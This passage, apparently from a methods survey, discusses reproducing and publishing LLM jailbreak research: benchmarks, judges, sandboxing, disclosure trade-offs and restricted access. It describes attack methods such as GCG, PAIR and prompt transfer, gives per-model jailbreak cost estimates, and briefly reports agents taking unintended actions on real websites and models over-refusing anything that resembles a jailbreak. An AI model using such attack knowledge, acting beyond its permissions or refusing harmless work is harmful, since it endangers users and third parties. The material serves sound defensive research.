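| AdversariaLLM | Test cases, attacks, judges, templates | Settings, exact tokens, responses and scores at every step | Nearly everything on open-weight targets, with small hardware differences |
| Inspect | How the evaluation runs and what the log contains | Configuration, every case, later edits | A whole run, if the task code and the target are still available |

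### How a fixed test goes out of date

A saved prompt is evidence about the models that existed when it was written. The most popular template from Jailbreak Chat succeeded in 90% of cases against Vicuna and in none against either GPT model, probably because OpenAI had already patched its models against it. If a new model resists the same template, that does little to distinguish it from its competitors, since most of them would resist it too.

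Developers can also train on public test cases, either deliberately or because the cases turn up in data collected from the web. HarmBench has a rule against tuning, but following it is voluntary. Chao and colleagues hope that developers will train on their archived prompts to make models safer, but the better that works, the less researchers can learn from the archive about other attacks. Researchers can check whether a model has trained on the public cases by writing new ones on the same topics. If attacks succeed much more often on the new cases, the model has probably learned the old ones. Benchmark organisers can also keep some cases private, as MLCommons does.

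The judge can go out of date as well. *A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes the poor accuracy of automatic judges partly to new attacks and new models, which produce unfamiliar kinds of text. Maintainers who add an attack to a framework should therefore check the judge again on responses to that attack.

Numbered releases solve part of the problem by letting organisers remove test cases that no longer distinguish stronger results from weaker ones and add recent attacks, while keeping every old release available for reruns. Papers then report the release number, and rerunning a few old attacks in the new release helps readers compare results across the two. Tools such as Jailbreak Foundry may help organisers add new attacks sooner.

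New releases do not help much with a new defence, because standard attacks are not tailored to how that defence works. In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues took prompts that had worked on undefended models and sent them to the same models behind a perplexity filter, which blocks text that looks statistically unnatural. Against Vicuna, the filter reduced the success rate of GCG, which produces strings of odd characters, from 80% to 3%. The success rate of PAIR, which writes ordinary sentences, stayed at 69%. Testing only against GCG would have made the filter look like an excellent defence.

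The prompts in that experiment also predated the filter, so nobody had designed them to get past it. Chao and colleagues say that such a test gives only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. Likewise, SmoothLLM reduced the strongest attack's success rate on Llama 2 from 90% to 0%, but this result covers only the prompts tested. To find out whether a defence withstands new attacks, researchers have to design attacks specifically for it, as Tramèr and colleagues did for thirteen defences. JailbreakBench deliberately leaves attack implementations open for this reason.

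Tailored attacks are a poor basis for ranking defences because each one is different and its strength depends on the skill and patience of the people who built it. A practical solution is to report results from both standard and tailored attacks. A standard attack gives a figure that others can compare and quickly repeat, while a tailored one usually comes closer to the worst case.

Another approach is to measure what an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was below $300 for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $24 for Grok's weakest area. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. A cost is easier to interpret than a success rate on 100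 saved requests, and it can rise as models improve. But it is only an upper limit on what a better attacker would need to spend, and repeating the measurement requires the same attacks and prices.

### Running attack code safely

Attack code often comes from strangers, and many experiments run commands that a model writes during the test. Such code and commands can damage the researcher's computer or reach systems outside the experiment.

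The libraries that a framework depends on are also a risk. JailbreakBench can send requests through LiteLLM, a library that gives programs one interface to many model providers. In March 2026, LiteLLM (2026) reported a suspected supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with software before users install it. The affected versions were 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. LiteLLM published checksums for the versions it had verified and released 1.83.0 through a rebuilt release process. An installation script set to install the newest version could have fetched an affected one while it was available. Naming an earlier version in the script would have prevented this.

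Pinning a version number is safer with a file hash. Digital signatures add evidence about who produced the file, and LiteLLM changed its signing method in November 2026 so that signing no longer depends on a stored key. But the pinned version may itself be unsafe. A paper that listed LiteLLM 1.82.7 would send later readers to the affected release, so authors should check their pinned versions against security notices and publish a correction if one is unsafe.

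Data files can carry code as well. A Python pickle file, a common format for older model weights, can run commands when someone opens it, whereas the safetensors format stores only data. The UK AI Security Institute's reference page *inspect_ai.log* warns that one option for recalculating the results in an Inspect log runs the code in the log's task file, and tells users to choose it only for logs they trust.

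A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Inspect offers a Docker container and a "local" option, which uses the same file system as the evaluation. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxes*, the local option is suitable only when the evaluation already runs inside another sandbox.

File isolation does not necessarily block network access, so authors should document every outside service that their code contacts. At METR, an evaluation organisation, each test's configuration specifies the network access it needs. On METR's standard set-up, a test that specifies none normally gets no internet access. If a test requests access that the wider set of evaluations forbids, it will not start, according to METR's guide to high-risk evaluations. These protections do not automatically apply on other cloud providers, and METR tells users to verify the isolation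 there before relying on it.

Agents can also cause harm without running hostile code. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Researchers who test whether an attack can make an agent send emails, spend money or change a website should give the agent imitation services inside the sandbox. If the target is a hosted model, the program that calls it can run outside the sandbox and keep the API key there, so the agent's commands need no internet access.

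## Deciding what to publish: arguments for release and for withholding

A log detailed enough for readers to check an attack is often detailed enough for strangers to use it. Authors have to decide which files to make public, and papers from 2026 differ widely in what they release. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) offers a database of prompt templates, which its developers published after warning four AI companies. *JailBound* (2026) comes with code and aggregate results, but without the generated prompts, attack records or model checkpoints. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, withhold the prompts, templates, code and detailed settings, and do not disclose which twelve attacks they ran.

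### The case for release

A reader who sees only a success rate has to trust the authors' code, judge and arithmetic. That trust can be badly misplaced. The two judges gave the translation attack very different scores, and a reader would need the saved responses to tell which score is closer to the truth.

Public prompts also let teams test different defences on the same inputs. Within two months of JailbreakBench's preliminary release, other researchers, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, were already using its prompts, judge instructions and test cases, according to Chao and colleagues. Developers can also train models to refuse the prompts.

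Outsiders can confirm a developer's announced fix only if they have attack inputs that worked before it. Publishing the prompts lets anyone test the fix and repeat the test on later versions in case the weakness returns.

Release matters most to people outside the large laboratories. In JailbreakBench, GCG's searches used about 17 million tokens per case. A university group that can download the resulting prompts can study defences without paying for that search. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that covers JailbreakBench, predicts that easier comparison will speed up research and lead to stronger defences. If only the largest companies hold working attacks, the public has to rely on their claims about how safe their products are.

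### The case for withholding

Building an attack from a description takes skill, but anyone can paste a finished prompt into a chat window. Owiredu-Ashley therefore withheld the exact wording of successful prompts. The general strategies behind them were already in the literature, and precise templates would have been more useful for misuse than for research.

Some weaknesses also cannot be fixed. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that a developer who has released a model's weights cannot recall the existing copies and normally cannot see how people use them. A published jailbreak for such a model will keep working on every old copy. Jailbreaks are still useful to attackers even though people who have the weights can remove the safety training by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes more skill than pasting text, and many people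 use open-weight models through somebody else's application, where they cannot change the weights.

An attack may also work on models that its authors never tested. In JailbreakBench, strings that GCG had found using Vicuna also worked on OpenAI's models, though far more often on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4. *Papillon* (2024), which presents an automated jailbreak method, reports that prompts developed on one small open-weight model worked on another 70% of the time. Authors who test a single target can't tell how many other systems a release would affect.

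Finally, publishing an attack can lead to a poor fix. A developer may block the published strings, or train a model to recognise them, and leave the underlying weakness in place. The published attack then fails while a reworded version still works. Maple and colleagues kept their attacks secret partly to prevent this kind of overfitting.

Their results contain a possible sign of it. They calculate a "resilience gap", the share of safe responses to plain requests minus the share when the same requests arrive inside a jailbreak:

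resilience gap = safe rate without attack − safe rate under attack

Across eight open-weight models, the average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. But three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked. Those models may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Maple and colleagues also list other possible explanations, including real robustness, errors by the judge and models failing to understand the altered requests. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

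Withholding is also easier to reverse than release, because authors can publish a file later but can't recall copies that others have made. This is a reason to wait when the risk is unclear, although the target model may become unavailable in the meantime.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compare these effects by asking whether publishing a piece of AI research does more to help people misuse the technology or to help others prevent the misuse. Their main factors are as follows.

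| Factor | For attackers | For defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Having the knowledge anyway | Could they discover it themselves or get it from one another? | Could they discover it themselves, and do they already know about the problem? |
| Ability to use it | Do they read research, can they follow it, and what else would they need? | The same questions |
| Results of using it | Can they turn knowledge about a defence into a better attack? | How many people will look for a solution, does a good one exist, and how hard is it to spread? |

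Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls within it depends on what authors release. A scientific insight mainly helps experts. Code helps people who couldn't have written it, and trained weights help people who couldn't have afforded the training. Almost anyone can use a finished jailbreak prompt.

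Much of the debate about releasing AI research borrows from software security, where researchers usually publish a flaw after giving the vendor time to fix it. When OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 text generators in 2019, it called the delay "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics called for openness with arguments from the same field, saying that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat.

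Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison with software is often misleading. Disclosure works well for software because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

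They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main examples are AI tools that exploit human habits. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone relied on people's trust in a familiar voice, which nobody can patch like a software flaw.

Publishing the same jailbreak prompt could help defenders more when it targets a hosted model and attackers more when it targets an open-weight one. The provider of a hosted model can change it for every user at once, much as a company repairs its website, although the repair may be incomplete. A downloaded model is more like a physical lock, because its developer has no way to update every copy.

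The framework lists factors but gives no method for measuring or weighing them, so two careful authors could reach opposite answers. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that this needs much more work. They consider only deliberate misuse and its prevention. They also say that the wider benefits of open science may justify a release that harms security.

Their most debatable advice is that authors should ignore the chance that another group will soon publish the same thing, and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This stops researchers from using one another as an excuse to publish. But it seems too strict for an author who knows that a rival team will publish the same prompts next week. Withholding them would protect almost nobody and would still make the paper harder to check.

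Shevlane and Dafoe also advise authors to judge a line of research rather than a single paper. Some people dismissed the risk from GPT-2 because its text was hard to direct, but the text of later models soon became easier to direct. Similarly, a single improvement may be enough to make an unreliable attack reliable.

Publishing a written description of an attack without its code offers less protection against misuse than it did in 2020. Many would-be attackers could not then turn a paper into a working program, but *Jailbreak Foundry* and *Paper2Skill* (2026) both describe systems that do this for published jailbreaks.

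### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what is already there. Kapoor and colleagues developed the idea for open-weight models, which they compare with closed models and with older technology such as web search. For the artefacts of an attack paper, it would be

marginal risk = risk of misuse with the release − risk of misuse without it

Kapoor and colleagues break the analysis into six steps:

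1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the release, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without the release.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the release adds to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainties.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six could not show an increase in risk on their own, though this did not make the studies wrong.

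Kapoor and colleagues reached opposite results in their two worked examples. They judged that open models added little risk when used to search for software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They found a considerable added risk from sexual images of real people made without consent. Open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce, and good defences were hard to find.

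Such assessments can go out of date quickly, as the software example shows. It was based on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). Mythos 5 is not an open model, so this does not refute the 2024 finding, but anyone who relies on it now should repeat the analysis.

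The most serious objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose that every new collection of jailbreaks raises the risk by 5% over what was already public. Each release looks minor, but after 20 of them the risk is about 2.7 times its original level (1.05^20). *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same problem for AI models. If developers compare each new model with the most dangerous ones already available, every model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

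Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models. They remark that a regulator would hardly let an airline reduce its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that companies may each behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparison with every available model, since some widely available ones lack sufficient safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers still had no shared baseline.

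A percentage can mislead even when the baseline is clear. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Doubling a tiny risk may matter less than slightly increasing the risk of a biological attack.

Researchers who publish attacks face the same difficulties when they argue that their material is already public. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) collects 1,554 prompts from earlier academic data sets, and its ethics statement notes that all of them were already available. The added risk is probably small, because a request for malicious code is of little use if the model refuses it. A collection of jailbreaks sorted by which ones still work would add more risk, because the sorting would save an attacker most of the effort even if each prompt were already on the web.

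Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework is not enough on its own to decide on a release. It does not compare the risk with the benefits of release or the drawbacks of withholding, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### JailbreakBench's reasons, two years later

Chao and colleagues shared their prompts with leading AI companies before publishing them in 2024. They justified publication by saying that the code for most attacks was already public, that search engines could supply most of the information the prompts asked for, and that developers could use the prompts to train safer models.

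#### Attack code was already public

This was a good argument in 2024 because the public attacks worked on the leading models. The strongest attack in JailbreakBench succeeded in 93% of cases on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 78% on GPT-4. Even then, the archive gave a determined person few new abilities, though it saved attackers the trouble of running the code.

Plenty of attack code is still public, but some current models are much harder to attack. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5 describes separate AI systems that detect possible misuse, including jailbreak attempts, and stop the main model from responding. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This is a company's account of its own product, and it does not rule out less serious jailbreaks. But FAR.AI's cost estimates, described in the previous section, also suggest that Fable 5 is much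 harder to jailbreak than Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This argument for release still holds for a model that public attacks can already defeat, but not for a well-protected one, because a working prompt would give attackers something that most of them don't have.

#### The information was already on the web

The evidence available in 2024 also supported this. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from that year that found language models gave people little more access to the information needed for a biological attack than the internet did.

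Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 is less reassuring. The company treats the model as having dangerous capabilities related to known chemical and biological weapons. It judges the model to be below its threshold for novel weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These attackers already have search engines, so that help must go beyond what they can find by searching.

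The effect on less skilled people is harder to judge. According to the newsletter report *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic believes the model cannot replace human expertise in developing these weapons, but finds it "difficult to say" whether someone with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use it to develop them. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards, so a jailbreak that defeated them could expose some of the same abilities.

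The argument is still reasonable for much of what JailbreakBench covers, such as phishing emails, and for the older models it tested. The argument is weakest where a current model can solve problems for the user that a web page cannot.

#### The prompts help train defences

The argument for release that has held up best is that it helps developers improve their defences. Anthropic says it gave Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers a wider safety margin while it works on their robustness and false positives, and that they still block some harmless requests. Real attacks, together with harmless requests that resemble them, could help developers distinguish the two more accurately.

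Authors can share attack prompts privately with a large developer, so public release mainly helps people they would not think to contact, such as academic groups, small companies and researchers who enter the field later. Authors can also publish some of the prompts and keep the rest to test whether a defence works on unseen attacks.

### Releasing the code without its outputs

Many authors compromise by publishing the program that generates jailbreaks but withholding the jailbreaks themselves. *Papillon* promises in its open science statement to release the full attack program and the scripts and configuration files for reproducing all the results. It withholds the successful prompts and the harmful responses, but verified researchers can request them. *JailBound* divides its material similarly.

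Keeping the original prompts secret does not stop someone from using the program to generate new ones. *Papillon* reports a success rate of over 80% against GPT-4. If the code performs as described, someone who runs it on ten harmful requests can expect about eight working prompts.

Releasing attack code but withholding the finished prompts stops people who can't install and run research software. It also makes an attack on a hosted model more expensive and easier to notice. In JailbreakBench, the PAIR attack used an average of 51 queries per case against GPT-4, while a finished prompt may need only one. The extra queries give the provider a better chance of noticing the attack and closing the account. None of this protects a downloaded model, because nobody monitors the queries and the attacker needs only a suitable computer and some time.

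If an attack relies on a specially trained model to write its prompts, withholding that model's weights adds more protection, because an attacker would have to repeat the training.

Code can also remain dangerous for longer than prompts. A developer can block a list of known strings, but the program that generated them may find new ones that work on the updated model. If the underlying weakness remains, publishing the program could do more harm over time than publishing a few of its outputs, contrary to the assumption behind the usual compromise.

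If a paper releases its attack code but withholds the original prompts and responses, readers lose the evidence behind the reported success rate. Running the code produces new prompts and responses, which may show that the attack works but not whether the authors scored their own results correctly. Once the provider withdraws the target model, readers can't repeat the attack on it either.

| What authors publish | What an attacker still has to do | What readers cannot check |
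|---|---|---|
| Counts and a general description | Build the attack and run it | Nearly everything behind the counts |
| Code without prompts or responses | Run the code, pay for queries and avoid detection | Whether the original scores were correct |
| Prompts without code | Paste them in | How the authors found them, and whether the method can find more |
| Judge labels without prompts or responses | Build the attack and run it | Whether each label was correct |
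| Everything | Paste the prompts in, or run the code to find more | Little, while the target is available |

Researchers who withhold their prompts could more often publish their labels, a list showing which numbered test cases succeeded on which attempt. This list gives an attacker almost no help, but it lets readers recalculate the success rate and run the paired tests described earlier. Researchers rarely have a good reason to withhold it.

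### Three cases

The same questions lead to different choices for different attacks. In the table, the academic classifier is a research model that no product uses, and the retired model was available only through its provider.

| Question | Altered images for an academic classifier | Prompts for a retired hosted model | Prompts for a current hosted model in a high-harm domain |
|---|---|---|---|
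| What could a stranger do with the files? | Fool a research model | Nothing to the original target, but try them on newer models | Get dangerous help immediately |
| Could they easily get the same thing elsewhere? | Yes, with standard attack code | Perhaps, if newer models fall to public attacks | Probably not, if the safeguards are strong |
| Who can fix the weakness? | The defence's designers, with no users at risk meanwhile | Nobody needs to, unless newer models share it | The provider, for all its users |
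| Could the attack carry over? | Yes, to similar classifiers | Yes, and authors can test this | Yes, including to models whose providers do not know about it |
| What do readers lose without the files? | The chance to confirm that the images stay within the permitted change | Almost all means of checking, since nobody outside the provider can rerun the attack | Independent confirmation of a serious claim |
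| Reasonable choice | Publish everything | Publish the prompts that no longer work, and review the responses separately | Withhold the prompts, the responses and the generating code |

Tramèr and colleagues published their attack code partly to encourage others to re-examine defences. Code for attacking an academic classifier is of little use to an attacker, but it gives other researchers a strong test for the next defence. The decision to publish would change if a company used the same classifier, or a closely related one, to detect banned images or control entry to a building. Authors should therefore look for deployed versions before they publish, even when the target began as a research project.

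Suppose a team has 100 unpublished prompts that worked on the withdrawn `gpt-4-0125-preview`. No outsider can repeat the experiment, so the saved files are the only evidence for its result. The main danger of publishing them is that they might still work on newer models. The team can test this on several current systems, including open-weight ones. If none of the 100 works on a given model, the true success rate there could still be as high as 3.7%, by the interval calculation given earlier. That is probably low enough to publish prompts about minor fraud, but it may not be for prompts about biological weapons.

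The team needs to decide separately whether to publish the model's responses. A prompt may become useless once the model it targets is no longer available, but people could still use accurate instructions for causing harm. The team could publish the prompts and labels, remove the dangerous parts of the responses, and mark each removal.

People can keep running their copies of an open-weight model even after its developer stops supporting it, so authors should treat the model as a current target.

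Suppose a paper's prompts reliably make a current, leading hosted model help with a chemical weapon. The best argument for publishing them is that the provider might otherwise deny the problem or delay a fix, but the authors can make the problem public without releasing the prompts. They can publish the exact model version, the dates, the general type of request, the scoring method and the number of successes, and give the prompts themselves to the provider and approved reviewers. Publishing the prompts would also let the public verify the result, but it would give the same help to anyone who wanted the weapon.

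If the code could regenerate the prompts in an afternoon, the authors should withhold both. They can reconsider after a fix, but they need to test it with reworded prompts as well as the originals. If only the originals fail, the provider has blocked some strings without removing the weakness. The prompts may also still work on other companies' models, so a fix by one provider does not make them safe to publish.

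## Restricting access while allowing checks

Authors who decide against full publication can still let others check part of their work. The table compares the main ways to do this.

| Option | Who can check what | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted examples | Anyone can see what a few results look like | Careful editing | The authors pick the examples, and the cuts may hide the part in dispute |
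| Delayed release | Nobody at first, then everyone can check everything | Results stay unconfirmed during the wait | The target model disappears first, or the authors never release the files |
| Gated download | Approved people can check whatever the download contains | Someone has to vet applicants for years | A recipient leaks a copy, or the gatekeeper turns critics away |
| Sharing on request | Anyone who gets a useful answer | Almost nothing until somebody asks | The authors don't reply |
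| Public and private test splits | Anyone can check the public part, but only the organiser can check the private part | The organiser runs every official test and replaces old cases | Private cases leak, or the organiser makes a mistake that nobody else can see |
| Outside audit | The auditor can check everything, and everyone else relies on the auditor | Expert time, contracts and secure access | The auditor depends on the authors or sees only part of the evidence |

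### Redacted examples and delayed release

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence that trains an open-weight model to behave normally, but to give confident wrong answers to dangerous questions if someone removes its tendency to refuse. The paper prints two such answers beside those of an undefended model, with the critical true details masked. Russinovich picked one of the two because its errors are obviously harmless, and says that typical errors sound plausible to anyone without expert knowledge. Both examples also come from the training prompts. They help to explain the method, but they are not evidence of how often it works.

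Readers can also sometimes recover redacted text from other released files. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts and two of the five objectives, but released the conversation logs, the scores and the judges' written reasoning so that readers can examine individual scoring decisions. A response or a judge's comment may repeat part of a prompt, so authors have to search those files too. The paper also lists among its releases the fine-tuned model that wrote the prompts, which others could use to generate similar ones.

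Delaying release makes sense when the danger is likely to fade, for example because a provider is working on a fix. To avoid forgetting the release, authors can deposit the files in an archive that releases them automatically on a set date, as long as someone checks shortly beforehand that this is still safe.

### Gated downloads and sharing on request

With gated access, people identify themselves and accept conditions before they receive the files. SORRY-Bench, a data set for testing whether models refuse harmful requests, works this way, according to Maple and colleagues. Some conferences also give peer reviewers confidential access. The conditions can forbid copying the files or training on them, but the gatekeeper can't take a copy back. A leak is also hard to trace if every recipient has an identical copy.

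Gatekeepers may also favour applicants they know. A student or an unaffiliated critic may have good reason to check a result but weak credentials. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and an explicit right to publish unfavourable findings would help.

A promise to share data "on request" usually comes with no rules, and the evidence from biomedicine is discouraging. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, requested the data behind nearly 1,800 papers that had promised to share it, and received it for only about 7%. Biomedical researchers have to consider patients' privacy, so the rate may not carry over to computer science. But researchers who publish attacks have a similar excuse for not replying, since they would have to decide whether to trust a stranger with a working attack.

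The evidence from computer science is less direct because it concerns published files rather than replies to requests. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) cites a study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine learning papers from four leading security conferences. Only 40% of the papers included artefacts, and 44% of those artefacts ran successfully, which is about 18% of all the papers. Files that nobody has prepared for publication are unlikely to work better.

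Tramèr and colleagues had much more success, obtaining the source code of all thirteen defences they re-examined, some of it on request. But thirteen is a small sample, the papers were recent, and the teams behind the defences may have been keen to answer researchers who were about to publish an attack on their work. Authors who share files only on request could give them to a library or institute that will still answer after the authors change jobs. They could also publish how many requests they received and granted.

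### Public and private test splits

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into content (the prompts, answers and scoring rule) and design (what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does). They recommend keeping the content private and making the design public, as the organisers do for the SAT, an American college admission test. To illustrate the risk of public content, they cite a test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from a programming contest site but none of ten recent ones, probably because it had seen the older ones in training.

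MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs AI benchmarks, divides its safety benchmark, AILuminate, into a Practice set and an Official set, with about 24,000 prompts per language in total. It has published a tenth of the Practice set and supplies the rest of that set on request. It keeps the Official set private so that developers can't train on it. If a model scored much better on the Practice set than on the Official set, that would suggest its developer had trained on the Practice set.

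Testing a hosted model can compromise the secrecy of private prompts because, as Truong and colleagues point out, every test sends the prompts to the provider, which may store them. The security company Gray Swan keeps the test items for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private, but it tests models such as GPT-6.2 Astra that run only on their providers' servers, so the items' secrecy depends on what the providers keep. MLCommons left closed models out of its jailbreak benchmark partly for this reason.

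Old prompts also need replacing. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) describes a cycle in which staff retire prompts and commission new ones to fill the gaps. Hired suppliers wrote the first set, and MLCommons now wants volunteers and registered members of the public to contribute too. This should make the prompts more varied, but more people will know some of the private ones.

Outsiders can test a system on the Practice set, but MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, as of November 2025, prohibit publishing any result other than the official ones. The rule presumably exists to stop companies from advertising scores they gave themselves. As written, it would also apply to an independent researcher who found that an official score looked wrong.

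### What outsiders can check in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, released in October 2026, is the most developed example of restricted access in attack research. Maple and colleagues took 264 seed prompts from the Practice set, 24 for each of eleven kinds of hazard. They sent each prompt to eight open-weight systems, first unchanged and then rewritten using known jailbreak methods. They built twelve attacks but report results for eleven, because the automatic judge could not handle the twelfth properly. The attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%.

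The paper publishes an overall result for each named system, whereas MLCommons kept the systems anonymous in its version 0.5 results. The paper also gives results for each hazard and each category of attack, averaged over the systems. It withholds the prompts, code and attack names, as well as the models and instructions that make up the judge.

MLCommons says it keeps the complete evidence for authorised auditors and researchers. The paper gives no application process, selection criteria or deadline for authorisation, and does not specify what a reviewer may publish.

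| Claim | What an outsider can check today |
|---|---|
| Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% | The arithmetic, but no individual response |
| The benchmark tested eight named systems | That the models exist and can be downloaded. The paper gives no commit hashes or decoding settings |
| All the seeds came from the Practice set | Nothing, since the paper does not identify the 264 seeds |
| The attacks cover all eight categories of a published taxonomy | The taxonomy, but not which attacks the team used |
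| The judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses in a labelled sample | Whether that rate fits the other published figures |

The published figures are arithmetically consistent. The eleven hazard rates average to both headline figures. With 24 seeds and eight systems, each hazard should have 192 responses without an attack, and all eleven published rates correspond to a whole number out of 192. For example, the 1.56% rate for violent crimes is three responses. The total is 234 unsafe responses out of 2,112.

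The eleven attacks should produce 2,112 responses for each hazard. Five of the eleven published rates don't match any whole number of responses out of 2,112, but all five fit if one to three responses are missing, so a few responses probably failed or were unusable. Checks like these can catch typing errors and careless fabrication, but they can't show whether the judge scored the responses correctly.

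#### The judge's errors

The scoring is the weakest part of the benchmark. Maple and colleagues report that the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and marked 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe. They tuned it to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, which tends to increase false alarms.

A judge with that false positive rate would flag about 38% of responses as unsafe even if all eight systems were safe. The highest rate in the benchmark is 18.65%. Correcting the headline figures with the formula given earlier produces impossible success rates of −59% without an attack and −42% under attack. The judge must therefore have had a far lower false positive rate in the benchmark run than on the labelled sample. That sample consisted of 859 responses, based on 15 seeds, and may have contained fewer plain refusals, which are easy to score. All but 40 of the responses had only one human reviewer.

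So how often the judge was wrong in the benchmark itself can't be worked out from the published error rates, and the headline gap depends on this. If the systems were exactly as safe under attack as before, a rise of about eight percentage points in the judge's false positive rate would account for the whole gap. This could have happened, because Maple and colleagues say that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge, and they accept that the error may differ between the two conditions. Or the attacks may have done more damage than the figures suggest, and outsiders can't tell which is true without a sample of the responses.

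#### Other effects of the secrecy

After the run, Maple and colleagues discovered that one of the eleven attacks had used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B to write its prompts, although Qwen was also one of the eight systems under test. This may have made Qwen look more vulnerable than it is. They kept the result and calculated the largest possible effect. If R is Qwen's rate of unsafe responses under attack, removing that attack could lower it by at most (1 − R)/10, or six percentage points if R is 40%. Readers can verify this formula, but they could not have discovered the overlap because the list of attacks is secret.

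The team also failed to reproduce the published success rates of some attacks. Knowing which papers are affected would be useful to anyone who relies on them, but readers can't find this out.

Maple and colleagues do not publish hazard results for each system, partly because they cannot yet give a proper margin of error. The samples are so small that a system with no unsafe responses to 24 seeds could still have a true rate of up to 13.8%, by the interval method described earlier. That would normally be a reason to publish the counts with a warning. The better argument for withholding the results is that attackers could use them to find the open-weight model most likely to help with a particular crime.

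### Publishing the scores without the texts

In the August 2026 version of *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich promises to release the training and evaluation code, the settings for each model, the numeric verdicts, counts and scores, and lists of the data files with a hash for each file. Readers could then recalculate the paper's statistics from the individual verdicts, which readers of the MLCommons paper cannot do. The generated texts and the trained models stay private, and vetted researchers can see the full scoring instructions.

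The paper says that exactly reproducing the training runs and the judgements about content requires restricted inputs. It also says that the location of the public files has not been decided, so the policy in that version is a promise that has yet to be carried out.

One of the paper's own checks shows how much can depend on the texts. An automatic judge had labelled answers as fatally flawed if they contained an error that would make the requested procedure fail. An expert then reviewed 140 of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and could not decide on 39. Of the other 101, the expert found fatal flaws in about 86% of those the judge had called fatally flawed and in about 40% of those it had passed. If those rates hold in general, the true difference between two models in how often their answers are fatally flawed is about 45% of the measured difference (0.857 − 0.404 = 0.453).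 Russinovich therefore reports that the estimated benefit of the defence falls to roughly half. Someone with only the numeric verdicts would have recalculated the larger, less accurate benefit and found no mistake.

Authors who plan to withhold texts should still keep them so that vetted researchers can check the results. In one control experiment, the software counted how often a harmless marker phrase appeared but did not save the responses, so no one can check the count against them.

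### How independent an auditor is

An outside auditor can read the restricted files without making them public. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) distinguishes three levels of independence in evaluations of AI systems. First-party evaluators work for the provider, second-party evaluators have a contract with it, and third-party evaluators have no contract with it. These levels are also useful for judging how independent a benchmark's auditor is.

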